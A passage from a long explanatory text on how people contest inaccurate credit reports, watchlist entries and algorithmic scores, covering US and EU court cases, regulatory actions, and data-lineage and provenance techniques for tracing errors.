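In a study finished in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had researchers help 1,001 people check 2,968 of their credit reports for mistakes, and encouraged them to dispute any that could affect their credit. According to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports*, 26 per cent found at least one possible error that might affect their score. One in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. The company that produces the widely used FICO score then recalculated the participants' scores. Slightly more than one person in ten had a score that changed, about one in 20 by more than 25 points and one in 250 by more than 100. The errors could have made loans or insurance more expensive for 5 per cent of the participants.

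A slide deck in the files of the Utah Legislature cites the same study as showing that 97.8 per cent of credit reports are materially accurate. Both figures are fair, because the FTC's is a share of people and the slide deck's is a share of reports, and most people have three reports. If a lender buys the report with the error, the other two are little help to the borrower.

A more serious problem is that the study used the dispute process to decide what was an error. If a furnisher wrongly confirmed an entry, the FTC didn't count it as a corrected error. A bureau might also delete an accurate entry because the furnisher failed to answer, and that could look like a correction. The "one in five" figure may therefore be too low or too high, and it describes people who had expert help.

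In 2015 the FTC went back to the people whose disputes had failed. Its contractor interviewed 121 of the 179, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC continues to press concerns about credit report accuracy in follow-up report* (2015). Of those interviewed, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right, while 84, or nearly 70 per cent, still thought at least one entry was wrong. Thirty-eight of the 84 planned to continue their disputes, 42 planned to give up and four had not decided.

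People can be wrong about their own debts, as the 37 had been, so these figures are not a count of surviving errors. They do show that closure is poor evidence that a dispute was settled, because a bureau's statistics would not distinguish the 42 people who gave up from people who were satisfied.

### What went wrong at Equifax

Equifax's January 2025 settlement with the regulator gives the fullest account of what happens inside a credit bureau. Equifax did not admit the regulator's findings, which go back to October 2017.

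The CFPB found that in the vast majority of disputes, Equifax followed the furnisher's reply without reviewing it, even when documents Equifax held contradicted the reply. It acted on a consumer's documents only if they met strict, unpublished rules, such as showing the full account number. Many genuine documents show only part of the number, often for security. Staff never looked at most of the documents that people uploaded through the website.

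If a person disputed the same entry more than twice in 90 days, Equifax also presumed the later disputes frivolous unless they contained something new. It did not properly check whether its own mistake had caused the repeated disputes. Staff had to piece together the dispute history from several systems. Equifax's safeguards against reinserting deleted entries were also weak.

Equifax told some people in a single letter both that the disputed information was accurate and that it had been deleted. Between February 2022 and May 2023, about 250,000 people received letters saying that an investigation was still going on when it had finished.

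One failure especially relevant to AI began on 17 March 2022, when Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. For about three weeks, some scoring models counted from a fixed date instead of the current one when working out facts such as whether someone had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. More than 600,000 people got scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 lost 25 points or more. An affected person could have read their whole report and found every entry correct. People who file a dispute are asked to identify the wrong entry, but here the error was in the calculation, as it was in the Dutch probation service's OxRec.

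Equifax paid a penalty of $15 million, which comes to about $1.60 for each dispute it handles in a year. The money went to the regulator's penalty fund. The required changes may matter more:

- The website must offer every dispute code, with an example of each, and show people what kinds of document Equifax accepts as proof.
- Equifax must write rules for catching illogical replies, and resolve the contradiction before it closes the dispute.
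- It must track how often each furnisher confirms disputed entries, sends illogical replies or attracts repeat disputes, and identify persistently bad ones whose data it should remove.
- It must keep each dispute in a single record for three years, and check earlier disputes before rejecting a repeat one that it has not found frivolous.
- Result letters must show the entry before and after, and explain the codes that went to the furnisher.

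Tracking furnishers is the cleverest of these. A bureau can't tell from one two-digit reply whether a bank checked its records, but a bank that confirms nearly everything, and whose customers keep disputing the results, probably isn't checking. Equifax had until about May 2026 to launch the new website. It must report its progress to the CFPB every year under penalty of perjury, but this works only if someone at the agency reads the reports.

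### When the dispute is about law

Suppose a gym reports an unpaid membership to a credit bureau, and the customer says he cancelled it properly. They agree on the dates and the amount but disagree about what the contract meant. If the bureau calls the gym to check, it will hear only the gym's side.

US federal appeals courts differ on how far bureaus and furnishers must investigate a dispute like this. In *Reyes v. Equifax* (2025), the Fifth Circuit held that bureaus need not investigate whether a debt is legally valid. The Seventh and Ninth Circuits have ruled similarly. In *Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023), the Second Circuit declined to exclude all legal disputes and instead asked whether the error was "objectively and readily verifiable". The Eleventh Circuit applied that test to a furnisher in *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations* (2024), and counted as verifiable both transcription errors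 and cases where the law applies to the facts in a straightforward way. It added that furnishers, who hold the account, will sometimes have to settle legal questions that a bureau could leave alone.

According to Sarvadi, the bureaus argue that they have no power to summon witnesses, demand documents or rule on an unsettled point of law. The customer can take the gym to court, where a judge can do all three. If bureaus had to delete every debt whose validity they could not determine, a borrower could remove a real debt from the record by inventing a legal objection.

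The National Consumer Law Center replies that the statute already covers this. It requires bureaus to delete information that "cannot be verified", so a bureau that can't establish whether a debt is valid should remove it. Under the courts' reading, a company is protected when the entry it published is hard to verify. The group cites a Florida case in which a thief pleaded guilty to identity theft and fraud, yet the bureau and the lender kept the debt on the victim's report and the court excused them both.

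The advocates have a much stronger argument about the wording of the law. The practical concern about invented objections is real, but it is a reason to ask the furnisher for evidence, and it doesn't explain the Florida case, where a criminal court had already resolved the difficult question. The courts' test makes the most sense for disputes like the one over the gym contract, where the facts are clear and only a judge can decide their legal consequences.

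### A score with nothing behind it

For AI judgements, much depends on what exists outside the system that made the judgement.

| Mistaken judgement | What a routine check compares | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Face match to the wrong person | The name on file and the name the software returned | Proof that the person was elsewhere |
| Score from a faulty formula | The score on file and the score in the database | A recalculation with the correct formula |
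| Correctly calculated score for an honest person | The same, or a second run of the same model | The person's actual claims and receipts |
| False remark in an AI-written case note | The note and a saved copy of the note | The recording, if anyone kept it |

The errors in the first two rows resemble those the courts call readily verifiable. A wrong face match is like a debt filed under the wrong Social Security number, and a swapped formula is like a transcription error, provided someone can access the formula.

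The third row describes the position of the woman in the invented benefits case. Suppose the shared fraud register followed credit-report rules. She disputes the flag, and the register sends the agency a code. A clerk there finds her score of 0.91 in the database, sees that it is over the threshold and confirms the entry. A more diligent clerk runs the model again on the same data and gets 0.91 again. The repeated score adds no new evidence, though it may feel like a second opinion.

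She probably loses under the courts' test, because it is easy to verify that the model did produce 0.91, and no one can readily check whether she was likely to commit fraud. Under the advocates' reading, the agency would have to find support in her claims themselves or drop the flag, which is the result she deserves. But that reading would also remove every other disputed forecast, including the sound ones.

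One way out is to judge each entry by the claim it contains. "Model score 0.91, March" is a minimal claim, and the agency could reasonably keep it with a note of her response. "Suspected fraud", the label in the debt collector's spreadsheet, is an accusation, and anyone who wants to keep it should have evidence that did not come from the model.

It is also unsettled which scores the credit-reporting law covers. In November 2024 the CFPB told employers that the algorithmic worker scores they buy from outside firms would generally count as consumer reports, giving workers the right to dispute them. The CFPB withdrew that guidance in May 2025, as Kuehn and colleagues report. The statute did not change, so a worker could still argue in court that such a score is a consumer report, but without the CFPB's backing.

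### Real complaints in a flood

People who can't get a bureau to fix an error can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company and asks for an answer. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) counts almost 4.8 million complaints about credit reporting between January 2024 and June 2025, about 3.9 million of them about the three big bureaus. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) puts the total for 2025 alone at 5.8 million. Fewer people than that complained, since one person can use the form to complain about four companies at once.

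The industry has long said that many of these disputes are bogus. In 2006 TransUnion estimated that credit repair firms generated 12 to 20 per cent of the disputes it received, although two furnishers said they saw few or none. The deletion rule gives such firms a reason to send disputes in bulk, because even an accurate debt is removed if the lender doesn't reply in time. With language models, writing the letters takes almost no effort. The CFPB lists these models, AI agents and social media personalities who give credit advice among the factors driving the growth or complicating the response. The agency calls its system "overwhelmed by fictitious claims" in a recent report quoted in WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026).

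Some of the complaints are surely fictitious, but it matters who decides which ones. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected fraud by the consumer, and one bureau accounted for more than 90 per cent of them. Fraudsters have little reason to favour one bureau when the form lets them write to all three, so that bureau probably uses a much looser test for suspected fraud than the others. The law firm Goodwin, reviewing the year's enforcement in March 2026, notes that bureaus' software also rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, and that people who ask ChatGPT for help with a truthful letter are likely to get the same phrases as others.

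Credit bureaus and consumers give different accounts of whether a dispute took place. Around 90 per cent of the people complaining of a wrong entry or a bad investigation said they had already raised it with the bureau. Equifax confirmed this for about 37 per cent and TransUnion for about 30 per cent, while Experian reported earlier disputes slightly more often than the consumers did. Such large differences on a yes-or-no question suggest that the companies' records or definitions are at fault. They also cast doubt on whether anyone can reliably distinguish nuisance repeat disputes from those filed by people whose first dispute failed.

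Companies told the CFPB that they had given non-monetary relief, such as a corrected entry, in 40 per cent of the credit-reporting complaints they received in 2025, and only an explanation in 51 per cent. ProPublica analysed federal data and found that TransUnion and Experian had greatly reduced the share of complaints they resolved in the customer's favour after the Trump administration cut back the agency. TransUnion's rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October, according to ProPublica figures quoted by Public Citizen. Experian had resolved nearly 20 per cent in consumers' favour in 2024, but four senators write in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers* that it appears to have closed nearly every complaint in 2025 without relief.

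The rise in complaints could largely explain the fall in relief at TransUnion, but not at Experian. Complaints of all kinds about doubled between 2024 and 2025. If every extra complaint had been baseless, the share deserving relief would have fallen by half, which is close to what happened at TransUnion. Experian's share would have fallen from 20 per cent to about 10. It fell to almost nothing, which means that Experian stopped granting relief to people who would have received it the year before.

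PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* reports that in 2026 the CFPB changed its complaint form to remind people to exhaust their dispute rights with the credit bureau first and to keep out abusers. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Trump-Vought Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Takes Steps* objects that the new warnings will intimidate people with real problems and follow requests the industry made a month earlier. Sorting disputes by the evidence attached would be fairer than sorting them by their wording, but it would require someone to review that evidence.

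### Who still enforces the rules

The dispute rights are all still in the statute, but the federal regulator, the CFPB, now does much less to enforce them. According to Goodwin, it dropped six credit-reporting cases in the first months after the change of administration, including one against TransUnion, and has largely stopped making new rules on credit reporting. It is still suing Experian over its handling of disputes. A staffing plan described by WTOP would cut the complaints team by 40 per cent from its size at the start of 2025.

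That leaves private lawsuits and the states. Individuals can sue bureaus and furnishers over errors that meet the courts' test for what is verifiable. State attorneys general can enforce the federal act, and in 2015, 32 of them obtained a settlement that changed how the bureaus treat disputes and mixed-up files. New York reached a $725,000 settlement with Equifax in January 2025 over the faulty scores, which affected more than 75,000 of the state's residents. In February 2026, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) asked California's financial regulator to start examining the bureaus itself.

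About half the states also have their own credit-reporting laws, and the centre wants them to make clear that the bureau must show an entry is verifiable, rather than the consumer having to prove it false. That would help someone disputing an AI score more than any improvement to the forms. But such rules could face a challenge, because the CFPB declared in October 2025 that the federal act generally overrides state laws on broad areas of credit reporting.

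## Challenging a judgement that is secret or only a score

A person disputing a credit report can read the entry and say that it is false. Americans on the terrorist watchlist usually can't find out whether they are on it. People scored by a model may be able to see their score, but a number such as 0.91 is not a statement that they could disprove with a letter from a relative. US courts have dealt with secrecy mainly in cases about the no-fly list, and with inferences about people mainly in cases about credit bureaus.

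### Complaining about a list nobody will confirm

Anyone who has trouble at a US airport or border can complain to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs for the Department of Homeland Security. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the programme now works. The traveller describes what happened and sends identity documents and anything else that might help. If the traveller's details match or nearly match an entry on the terrorist watchlist, staff pass the complaint to the FBI-run Threat Screening Center (its name since March 2025), which keeps the list. The center works out whether the traveller is the listed person and, if so, whether that person should stay listed. It consults the agency that nominated the person for the list, which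 gives that agency a say in the review of its own accusation.

It is relatively easy to help a traveller who has been mistaken for someone on a watchlist. The TSA adds the traveller to a "Cleared List" and issues a seven-digit number to enter when booking flights, and the border agency can create an override record so that its officers stop pulling the person aside. Neither fix changes the watchlist, and the TSA's works only if the traveller enters the number correctly every time.

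Most people get a letter that neither confirms nor denies that they are on the list, much like the one Ibrahim received in 2006. But if US citizens or permanent residents cannot board a plane because they are on the no-fly list, the programme tells them that they are on it. If they ask why, a further letter names the criterion the government applied and may summarise the unclassified evidence. They can reply with their own evidence. The screening center then makes a recommendation, and the head of the TSA removes them from the list, keeps them on it or sends the case back. After that they can go to a federal appeals court.

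All this covers only travel, but agencies also use the watchlist when they consider passports, security clearances, immigration benefits and gun purchases, and police see it during traffic stops. Transport workers, such as lorry drivers, have a separate appeal if they lose a security credential. The TSA may send them a summary of the damaging information but won't confirm that they are on the watchlist. Ordinary travellers who are merely searched at every airport aren't told the reasons or whether they are on the list.

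### Thirteen letters without an answer

The extra steps for people on the no-fly list exist because of *Latif v. Holder*, a lawsuit that began in June 2010. The thirteen plaintiffs, all US citizens barred from flights, had complained to the programme and received uninformative letters. Judge Anna Brown's *Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 2014) describes what happened to them, based on facts the government did not contest at that stage. Ayman Latif, a former marine, was stuck in Egypt and missed the evaluations he needed to keep his veteran's disability benefits, which fell from $899 a month to nothing. Raymond Knaeble, an army veteran, could not fly home from Colombia for a medical examination and lost a job offer in Qatar. He eventually spent twelve days travelling back through Panama and Mexico.

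Latif's benefits show how an error can affect another office's decisions without being copied into its records. The benefits office could act on his missed appointments without knowing about the no-fly list, so a search of its files for the word "terrorist" would have found nothing.

Brown applied the test that US courts use for fair procedure, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A judge weighs the person's interest, the risk of error under the current procedure together with the value of better safeguards, and the government's interest. She gave the government's interest great weight but thought the risk of error was high, for two reasons that made each other worse. Officials needed only "reasonable suspicion", the standard for a brief police stop in the street, which is well below "more likely than not". They also based their decisions on a file to which travellers could add nothing useful,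 because they did not know what was in it. Going to court did not help much, since the judges read the same one-sided file and asked only whether the suspicion was reasonable.

The government replied that it audited the list regularly and had improved its quality checks. In response, Brown cited Ibrahim's case, in which nobody had discovered the mistake for almost nine years.

Brown ruled that the programme violated both the constitution and Congress's instruction to give travellers a way to correct wrong information. The government had to tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list, and why, in enough detail for them to send relevant evidence. It also had to put that evidence in the file for officials and judges to read. She let the government decide how to meet these requirements. It could write unclassified summaries or show the secret material to a lawyer with security clearance.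 It could withhold the reasons altogether, but only if it justified this case by case and a court could review the decision.

In April 2015 the US government announced that it would tell citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the no-fly list, and possibly why, according to the ACLU's *Kashem et al v. Barr et al*. It also told several of the plaintiffs, who had by then been in court for almost five years, that they were not on the list.

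### "Concerns" about a trip

Five plaintiffs challenged the new procedure in the appeals court, but one dropped out in June 2019, before the court ruled. The government had told the other four that it was keeping them on the list. Three of these men had received fairly specific allegations, such as weapons training in Somalia, which they disputed and no court had tested. In its letter to the fourth man, the government gave only one sentence of explanation, that it had "concerns about the nature and purpose of" a trip he had made to Yemen in 2010. It gave the details to the judge in secret.

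It is hard to know how to answer that letter. The man could send his plane tickets, or statements from the people he stayed with. But if the concern was about someone he met there, the tickets would be irrelevant. If an informant had confused him with another traveller, he would not know he needed to prove where he was on a particular day.

The appeals court nevertheless ruled for the government. In *Kashem v. Barr*, Fisher (2019) wrote for the court that people on the no-fly list are presumptively entitled to a full statement of reasons and to the original evidence, including any in their favour. The government may withhold classified material that truly affects national security, but it must reduce the unfairness where it can, for example with a summary or a cleared lawyer. This rule is generous, but it gave the four men nothing further, because the court found that the procedure had been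 sufficient or that any error had done no harm. They had no right to a hearing where they could question witnesses. None of them had sent evidence with his reply. The ACLU (2019), which represented them, noted on the day of the ruling that the four had never faced criminal charges and had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

The men had also asked for a higher standard of proof. They argued that reasonable suspicion allowed officials to list somebody who might be a threat even if the officials had concluded that he probably was not. Fisher conceded that the government had found no case in which such a low standard justified such a serious and open-ended restriction. He accepted the standard anyway because Congress had told the TSA to stop people who "may be" a threat.

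That part of the ruling matters for scores as well as for secret lists. A no-fly listing is a forecast, because the criteria describe a threat of committing terrorism. Two experts for the plaintiffs said they knew of no method that could reliably predict terrorist acts, but the court held that criteria are not too vague merely because they require a prediction. Disclosure would therefore have solved only part of the men's problem, since a person can prove that he never went to Yemen but not that he will never attack anyone.

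### The case for silence

The government has a serious argument for secrecy. According to GAO, officials fear that people who learn they are on the list will change their behaviour and destroy evidence, and that disclosure could reveal how investigators found them. If five people planning an attack all filed complaints and the programme told each of them whether they were listed, they could choose someone who wasn't to carry the bomb. Refusing to answer only the people on the list would reveal who is listed, so the programme has to refuse everybody, including the innocent.

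Revealing why a person is listed can be more dangerous than revealing that they are listed. If only one informant knew about a meeting, a summary that mentions the meeting may identify the informant. Some of the evidence comes from foreign governments, which might stop sharing it if it were disclosed. Mistakenly removing someone from the list could also lead to hundreds of deaths, a far greater harm than the years of travel a person may lose to a mistaken listing. The government's *Defendants’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2015) presents the revised process as disclosure "where possible", which on this view is all that anyone can safely promise.

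The argument for secrecy is weakest for the no-fly list, because a person who is repeatedly refused boarding can guess why, and since 2015 the government has confirmed that guess for citizens. It works better for the selectee list. Airports also pick people for extra screening at random, so a real suspect learns very little from one search. By the tenth, the suspect has learned a good deal, and secrecy mostly keeps innocent people from finding out whether they are listed. The argument is also a weaker reason to withhold secret evidence from lawyers with security clearances, who could test it without passing it to their clients. Every additional reader creates some risk of a leak, but courts and agencies already accept that risk for their own staff.

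### A third came off the list

US citizens, nationals and permanent residents sent the programme about 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO found that only 289 were related to the terrorist watchlist.

| Outcome of the 289 complaints | Number |
|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 |
| Never on it, confused with somebody who was | 21 |
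| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 |

Excluding the 21 cases of confusion, 268 people who were on the list complained, and officials removed 88 of them, about a third. That share isn't an error rate, because some of the 88 may have belonged on the list when officials added them, and people who complain may differ from those who don't. The 171 unchanged cases are equally hard to interpret, because most of those people had to argue against evidence they had never seen. Still, since about a third of the complaints led to removal, officials were probably not reviewing these entries carefully enough before people complained.

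Few people used the later stages. Nine people on the no-fly list asked for reasons in that period. One moved to a less restrictive list, and the other eight were still waiting at the end of September 2023. The single appeal to the head of the TSA failed. Credit bureaus have about a month to finish an investigation, but the watchlist agencies had no overall deadline, and GAO recommended that they set one. GAO made 24 recommendations in all. The agencies accepted every one addressed to them and had completed one by August 2025.

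If someone who has already complained to the programme also sues, the screening center's informal policy is to give the other agencies ten days to send any information that might change the person's status. People sometimes come off the list as a result. A traveller who can afford a lawyer may therefore get a quicker review than one who has only filled in the form.

On 23 January 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that examines counterterrorism policy, published a report on the government's watchlist. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* summarises the main findings. The watchlist held more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans. Screening systems had flagged the wrong person in 40 per cent of possible matches. The board also found that the government prioritises collecting new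 information over reviewing old entries that may have become inaccurate.

In its report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended telling Americans that they are on the selectee list if officers have repeatedly sent them for extra screening and they have complained. It also asked the government to consider letting cleared lawyers see classified evidence. Both changes would be useful, but neither would help someone whose bank account had been frozen. Foreigners would get nothing, although board member Travis LeBlanc had suggested including citizens of close allies. Four days after the report came out, the White House moved to dismiss him and Edward Felten, according to LeBlanc and Felten's *Complaint* (2025). Just Security describes the board as effectively shut down, which leaves it unable to press for its recommendations.

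### A terrorist alert at the car dealer

Bad matches do similar damage when the list is public. The US Treasury publishes a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others Americans may not do business with. In the 2000s TransUnion began selling lenders an extra service that compared a customer's name with the names on this list and put an alert on the customer's credit report if it found a similar enough name. TransUnion had people's dates of birth but did not use them in the comparison.

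Sandra Cortez ran into the alert in 2005, when she tried to buy a car in Colorado. The software had matched her to a Colombian woman decades younger with a similar name. She asked TransUnion to remove the alert, but its staff told her that her credit report did not contain one. TransUnion left the alert out of the copies it sent to consumers, so only lenders saw it.

In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), the Third Circuit appeals court ruled that if TransUnion told lenders Cortez might be a terrorist, it had to show her the alert and investigate when she disputed it. TransUnion had argued that she had no right to see or dispute the alert because another company stored the Treasury data, so the alert was not part of her file. But the credit-reporting act defines a file as all the information a bureau records and retains about a person, "regardless of how the information is stored". The court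 upheld $50,000 in compensation and $100,000 in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from the jury's award of $750,000.

The ruling should stop a company from hiding a judgement by having a supplier compute it. But under the same act, a bureau need not include credit scores "or any other risk scores or predictors" when it shows people their files. Credit scores have separate disclosure rules, but for other scores the exception could be a serious obstacle. A company that has to reveal "possible terrorist match" may still be able to withhold "terrorism risk: 0.91".

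### No harm until somebody reads it

Six months after the Cortez ruling, TransUnion was still comparing only first and last names with those on the Treasury list. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealer in California with his wife and father-in-law. The salesman saw the alert and refused to sell him a car, saying he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought it in her own name. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file. It first sent him his credit report and a summary of his rights, neither of which mentioned the alert. In a separate letter, it told him that his name was a potential match to names on the Treasury list, but did not explain how to dispute this.

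Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who received similar letters between January and July 2011. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of them could not sue in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. The Court found that 1,853 of them had suffered a concrete harm resembling defamation, because TransUnion had sent reports on them to potential creditors during those seven months. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but there was no proof that any creditor had received it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their alerts to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

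Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, pointed out that TransUnion was in the business of selling the information in its files. It had sent out reports on nearly a quarter of the group in seven months, and he asked what percentage would be enough to count as a real risk. The majority answered that a risk of future harm may justify an injunction (a court order to stop or change something) but does not by itself justify damages. But several federal courts have read the credit-reporting act as giving individuals no right to an injunction, so a person may find the error early and still have no federal claim to bring.

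The best time to remove a false match is before anyone receives it, when there is only one record to change. Under *Ramirez*, however, a federal claim for damages may arise only after the error has spread, such as when a bureau has sent it to four lenders. A person who spots the alert and gets it deleted before then has no such claim. The rule also rewards companies for keeping poor records of where they sent their reports, because claimants must show that a report was sent to someone else.

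State courts do not have to follow the federal rule about who can sue, as Thomas noted, so some of these claims may continue there. People can still use the free dispute process before any harm occurs. But they have to know the alert exists, and TransUnion told the 8,185 about theirs only because they had asked for their files.

### Who decides when a bank follows a score

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with certain exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. Where the exception is based on a contract or the person's consent, they can still demand that a human review the case, and they can give their own view and contest the decision.

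The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that this rule can apply to credit bureaus, even though they only calculate a score and the bank decides whether to lend. A German woman had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it worked, but refused to disclose how it weighted her data. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA could claim it had made no decision.

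The requirement that the bank "draws strongly" on the score is the weak point. A bank that rejects almost everybody below a certain score clearly meets it. But if a loan officer also looks at payslips and savings, SCHUFA can argue that a person made the decision, and the applicant will need evidence from inside the bank to show otherwise.

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the applicant was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet that requirement. It might be enough to explain how far a change in the applicant's data would have changed the result.

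This is a sensible standard because it gives people something they can check. An applicant who is told "With two more years at your address we would have accepted you" knows which document to look for. But the standard has limits, since a company can accurately describe what would change the score even if the score is a poor guide to whether people pay their phone bills.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets. The court held that the company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's, rather than decide for itself what to withhold. This resembles the American practice of showing secret evidence to a judge, but the secrets here protect a business, and the authority or court can order disclosure if it finds that the applicant's rights outweigh them.

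### A score between an applicant and a job

US job applicants are trying to get some of the same rights from the credit-reporting act. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software helps large employers sort applications, in a California state court. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants, including information they never gave it, and scores them from zero to five for how well they suit the job. Employers may then reject applicants with low scores before any recruiter reads their applications. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses what applicants submit and what its customers provide.

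The applicants argue in their complaint that these scores are consumer reports. If so, an employer would have to tell applicants in advance that it was getting a report, obtain their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could then dispute mistakes. The federal regulator took a similar view of worker scores until it withdrew its guidance in 2025, so the applicants have to make the case without its help.

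The case depends largely on whether Eightfold supplies software or information about people. A firm that compiles profiles from outside sources and sells its assessments of them is much like a credit bureau. If it only ranks the CVs an employer already has, it is closer to a software vendor, and the employer is the one judging the applicants. The source of the data is therefore central, but applicants cannot easily discover it without suing. They would at least avoid the problem that defeated most of the class in *Ramirez*, which was showing that the information had gone to a third party, because hiring scores are made to be sent to employers.

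### What a challenger needs

A person who wants to contest a secret or inferred judgement needs notice of it, access to the inputs and the threshold, and a reviewer who can reach a different result. The woman in the invented benefits case, who has a fraud score of 0.91, would need all of these.

Notice has to come early enough to be useful. If the agency had written to her in March, before the housing authority looked at the register, she could have disputed the flag while she still had a chance of the flat. The agency should also tell people that a model produced their score and who received it. Cortez got notice of a sort from a car dealer, but then had to argue with a company that denied there was anything to dispute.

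The inputs are the facts about her that the model used, with their dates and sources. She can't disprove a score of 0.91, but she can show that the agency counted her brother as living with her after he had moved out. A list of the types of data is not enough, because "household information" doesn't tell her which fact to dispute, just as "concerns" about a trip to Yemen doesn't tell a person what to rebut.

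She needs to know the threshold to work out how much her score has to change. It was only 0.01 above the threshold, so correcting one input might be enough. She should also ask what the agency thinks a score above 0.90 justifies. If the agency treats the flag as grounds for checking her receipts, reasonable suspicion may be a fair standard, but if other bodies will use the flag to deny her housing, the agency should be able to show that she probably committed fraud.

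Finally, the reviewer needs evidence that the model did not have and the authority to remove the flag. It also helps if the reviewer works outside the unit that issued the flag. A benefits agency that handled thousands of disputes and never overruled its model would deserve the same suspicion as a bank that confirms every disputed debt.

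## Finding every copy: what data-lineage records can do

In the invented example, the benefits agency accepts in June that the woman's fraud flag was wrong, but it can see only its own bad entry. By then the flag has also reached a shared register, a debt collector and a housing authority, and the collector's software has used it to put her in the "pursue first" group. In Ibrahim's case, a judge ordered officials to search ten databases one after another. With good data lineage, staff could instead look up much of the route an error took.

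Data-lineage records let people trace an error in two directions. Tracing backward finds where an entry came from. A housing officer who sees "On fraud register" in the tenancy file would go back to the register's entry, then to the agency's flag, then to the score of 0.91 and the data the model used. Tracing forward finds what an entry affected, so it starts at the agency's flag and leads to everything that copied or used it. Most corrections need a backward trace first, because people tend to discover an error far from its source, at a car dealer's or an airport check-in desk. *Effective Data Cleaning with Continuous Evaluation*, by the database researcher Ilyas, describes the same problem in business, where analysts notice mistakes in finished reports that they usually can't edit, and the repair has to happen in the raw data.

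### Tables, columns and rows

Lineage tools differ in how finely they record these links.

| Level | What a record would show in the invented case | What staff learn about the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Table | The agency's flags table feeds the register's entries table | Which systems to search for her |
| Column | The collector's "priority" column depends on its "suspected fraud" column | Which of her details a flag could have changed |
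| Row | Her "pursue first" entry depends on the flag she got in March | Which of her details this flag did change |

Suppose the agency has flagged 30,000 people. The table-level and column-level records are the same for all of them. Some are in the collector's "pursue first" group because they owe a lot, and only a row-level record shows that this woman is there because of her flag.

Commercial platforms tend to trace data only to the level of columns. Microsoft illustrates lineage in Azure Databricks, a cloud data platform, with a query that joins two tables of car features and adds two columns together to make a third. The resulting records name the tables, the columns, the notebook that ran the query and the time. They don't identify individual cars, so the same kind of records for tables about benefit claimants wouldn't identify individual claimants.

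Coarse lineage still helps because it shortens the list of places to look. With the column-level record, staff would find the collector's priority column, which a search for the word "fraud" would miss. They would then have to look the woman up there and work out for themselves why she was in that priority group.

### Why, where and how

Database researchers have defined more exactly what "came from" can mean. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains the main definitions using a small travel website as an example. One table lists travel agencies and their phone numbers, another lists tours, and a query asks for the name and number of every agency that offers a boat tour. The result includes BayTours, which has two boat tours, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey.

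The simplest definition, which researchers also call lineage, collects every row that contributed to the result, so it includes the BayTours row and both boat tours. Either tour with the BayTours row would have been enough, so why-provenance lists each set of rows that suffices by itself: BayTours with the Santa Cruz tour, and BayTours with the Monterey tour. If somebody had entered the Santa Cruz tour by mistake, the why-provenance would show that BayTours still belonged in the result.

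Where-provenance identifies the cell that supplied a copied value. The phone number came from the phone column of the BayTours row, although it appears in the result because of the tours. How-provenance is a formula showing how the query combined the rows, including whether it used the same row twice.

Where-provenance helps with correcting downstream copies but is little help with derived records. The collector's staff would need why- or how-provenance to connect the words "pursue first" with the flag, because nobody copied those words from the agency.

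Where-provenance can also carry a correction to copies of the data. Cheney and colleagues describe DBNotes, a research system that attaches notes to individual cells and passes them on whenever a query copies the cell. A note reading "withdrawn in June" could follow the woman's flag into every table that took it from the agency's. But which notes appear can depend on how the query is written. The travel agencies' names are in both tables, and a programmer can write the query to take them from either one. The results are identical, but a note on one table's copy of a name appears only if the query used that table. DBNotes has a setting that gathers the notes from every equivalent way of writing the query, and anyone who relied on such notes for corrections would want it switched on.

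### Setting the false match to zero

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) expresses how-provenance in something close to school algebra. Each row gets a letter. If a result needs two rows together, the database multiplies their letters. If either of two routes would produce the result, it adds the expressions for the two routes. Present rows count as 1 and absent rows as 0.

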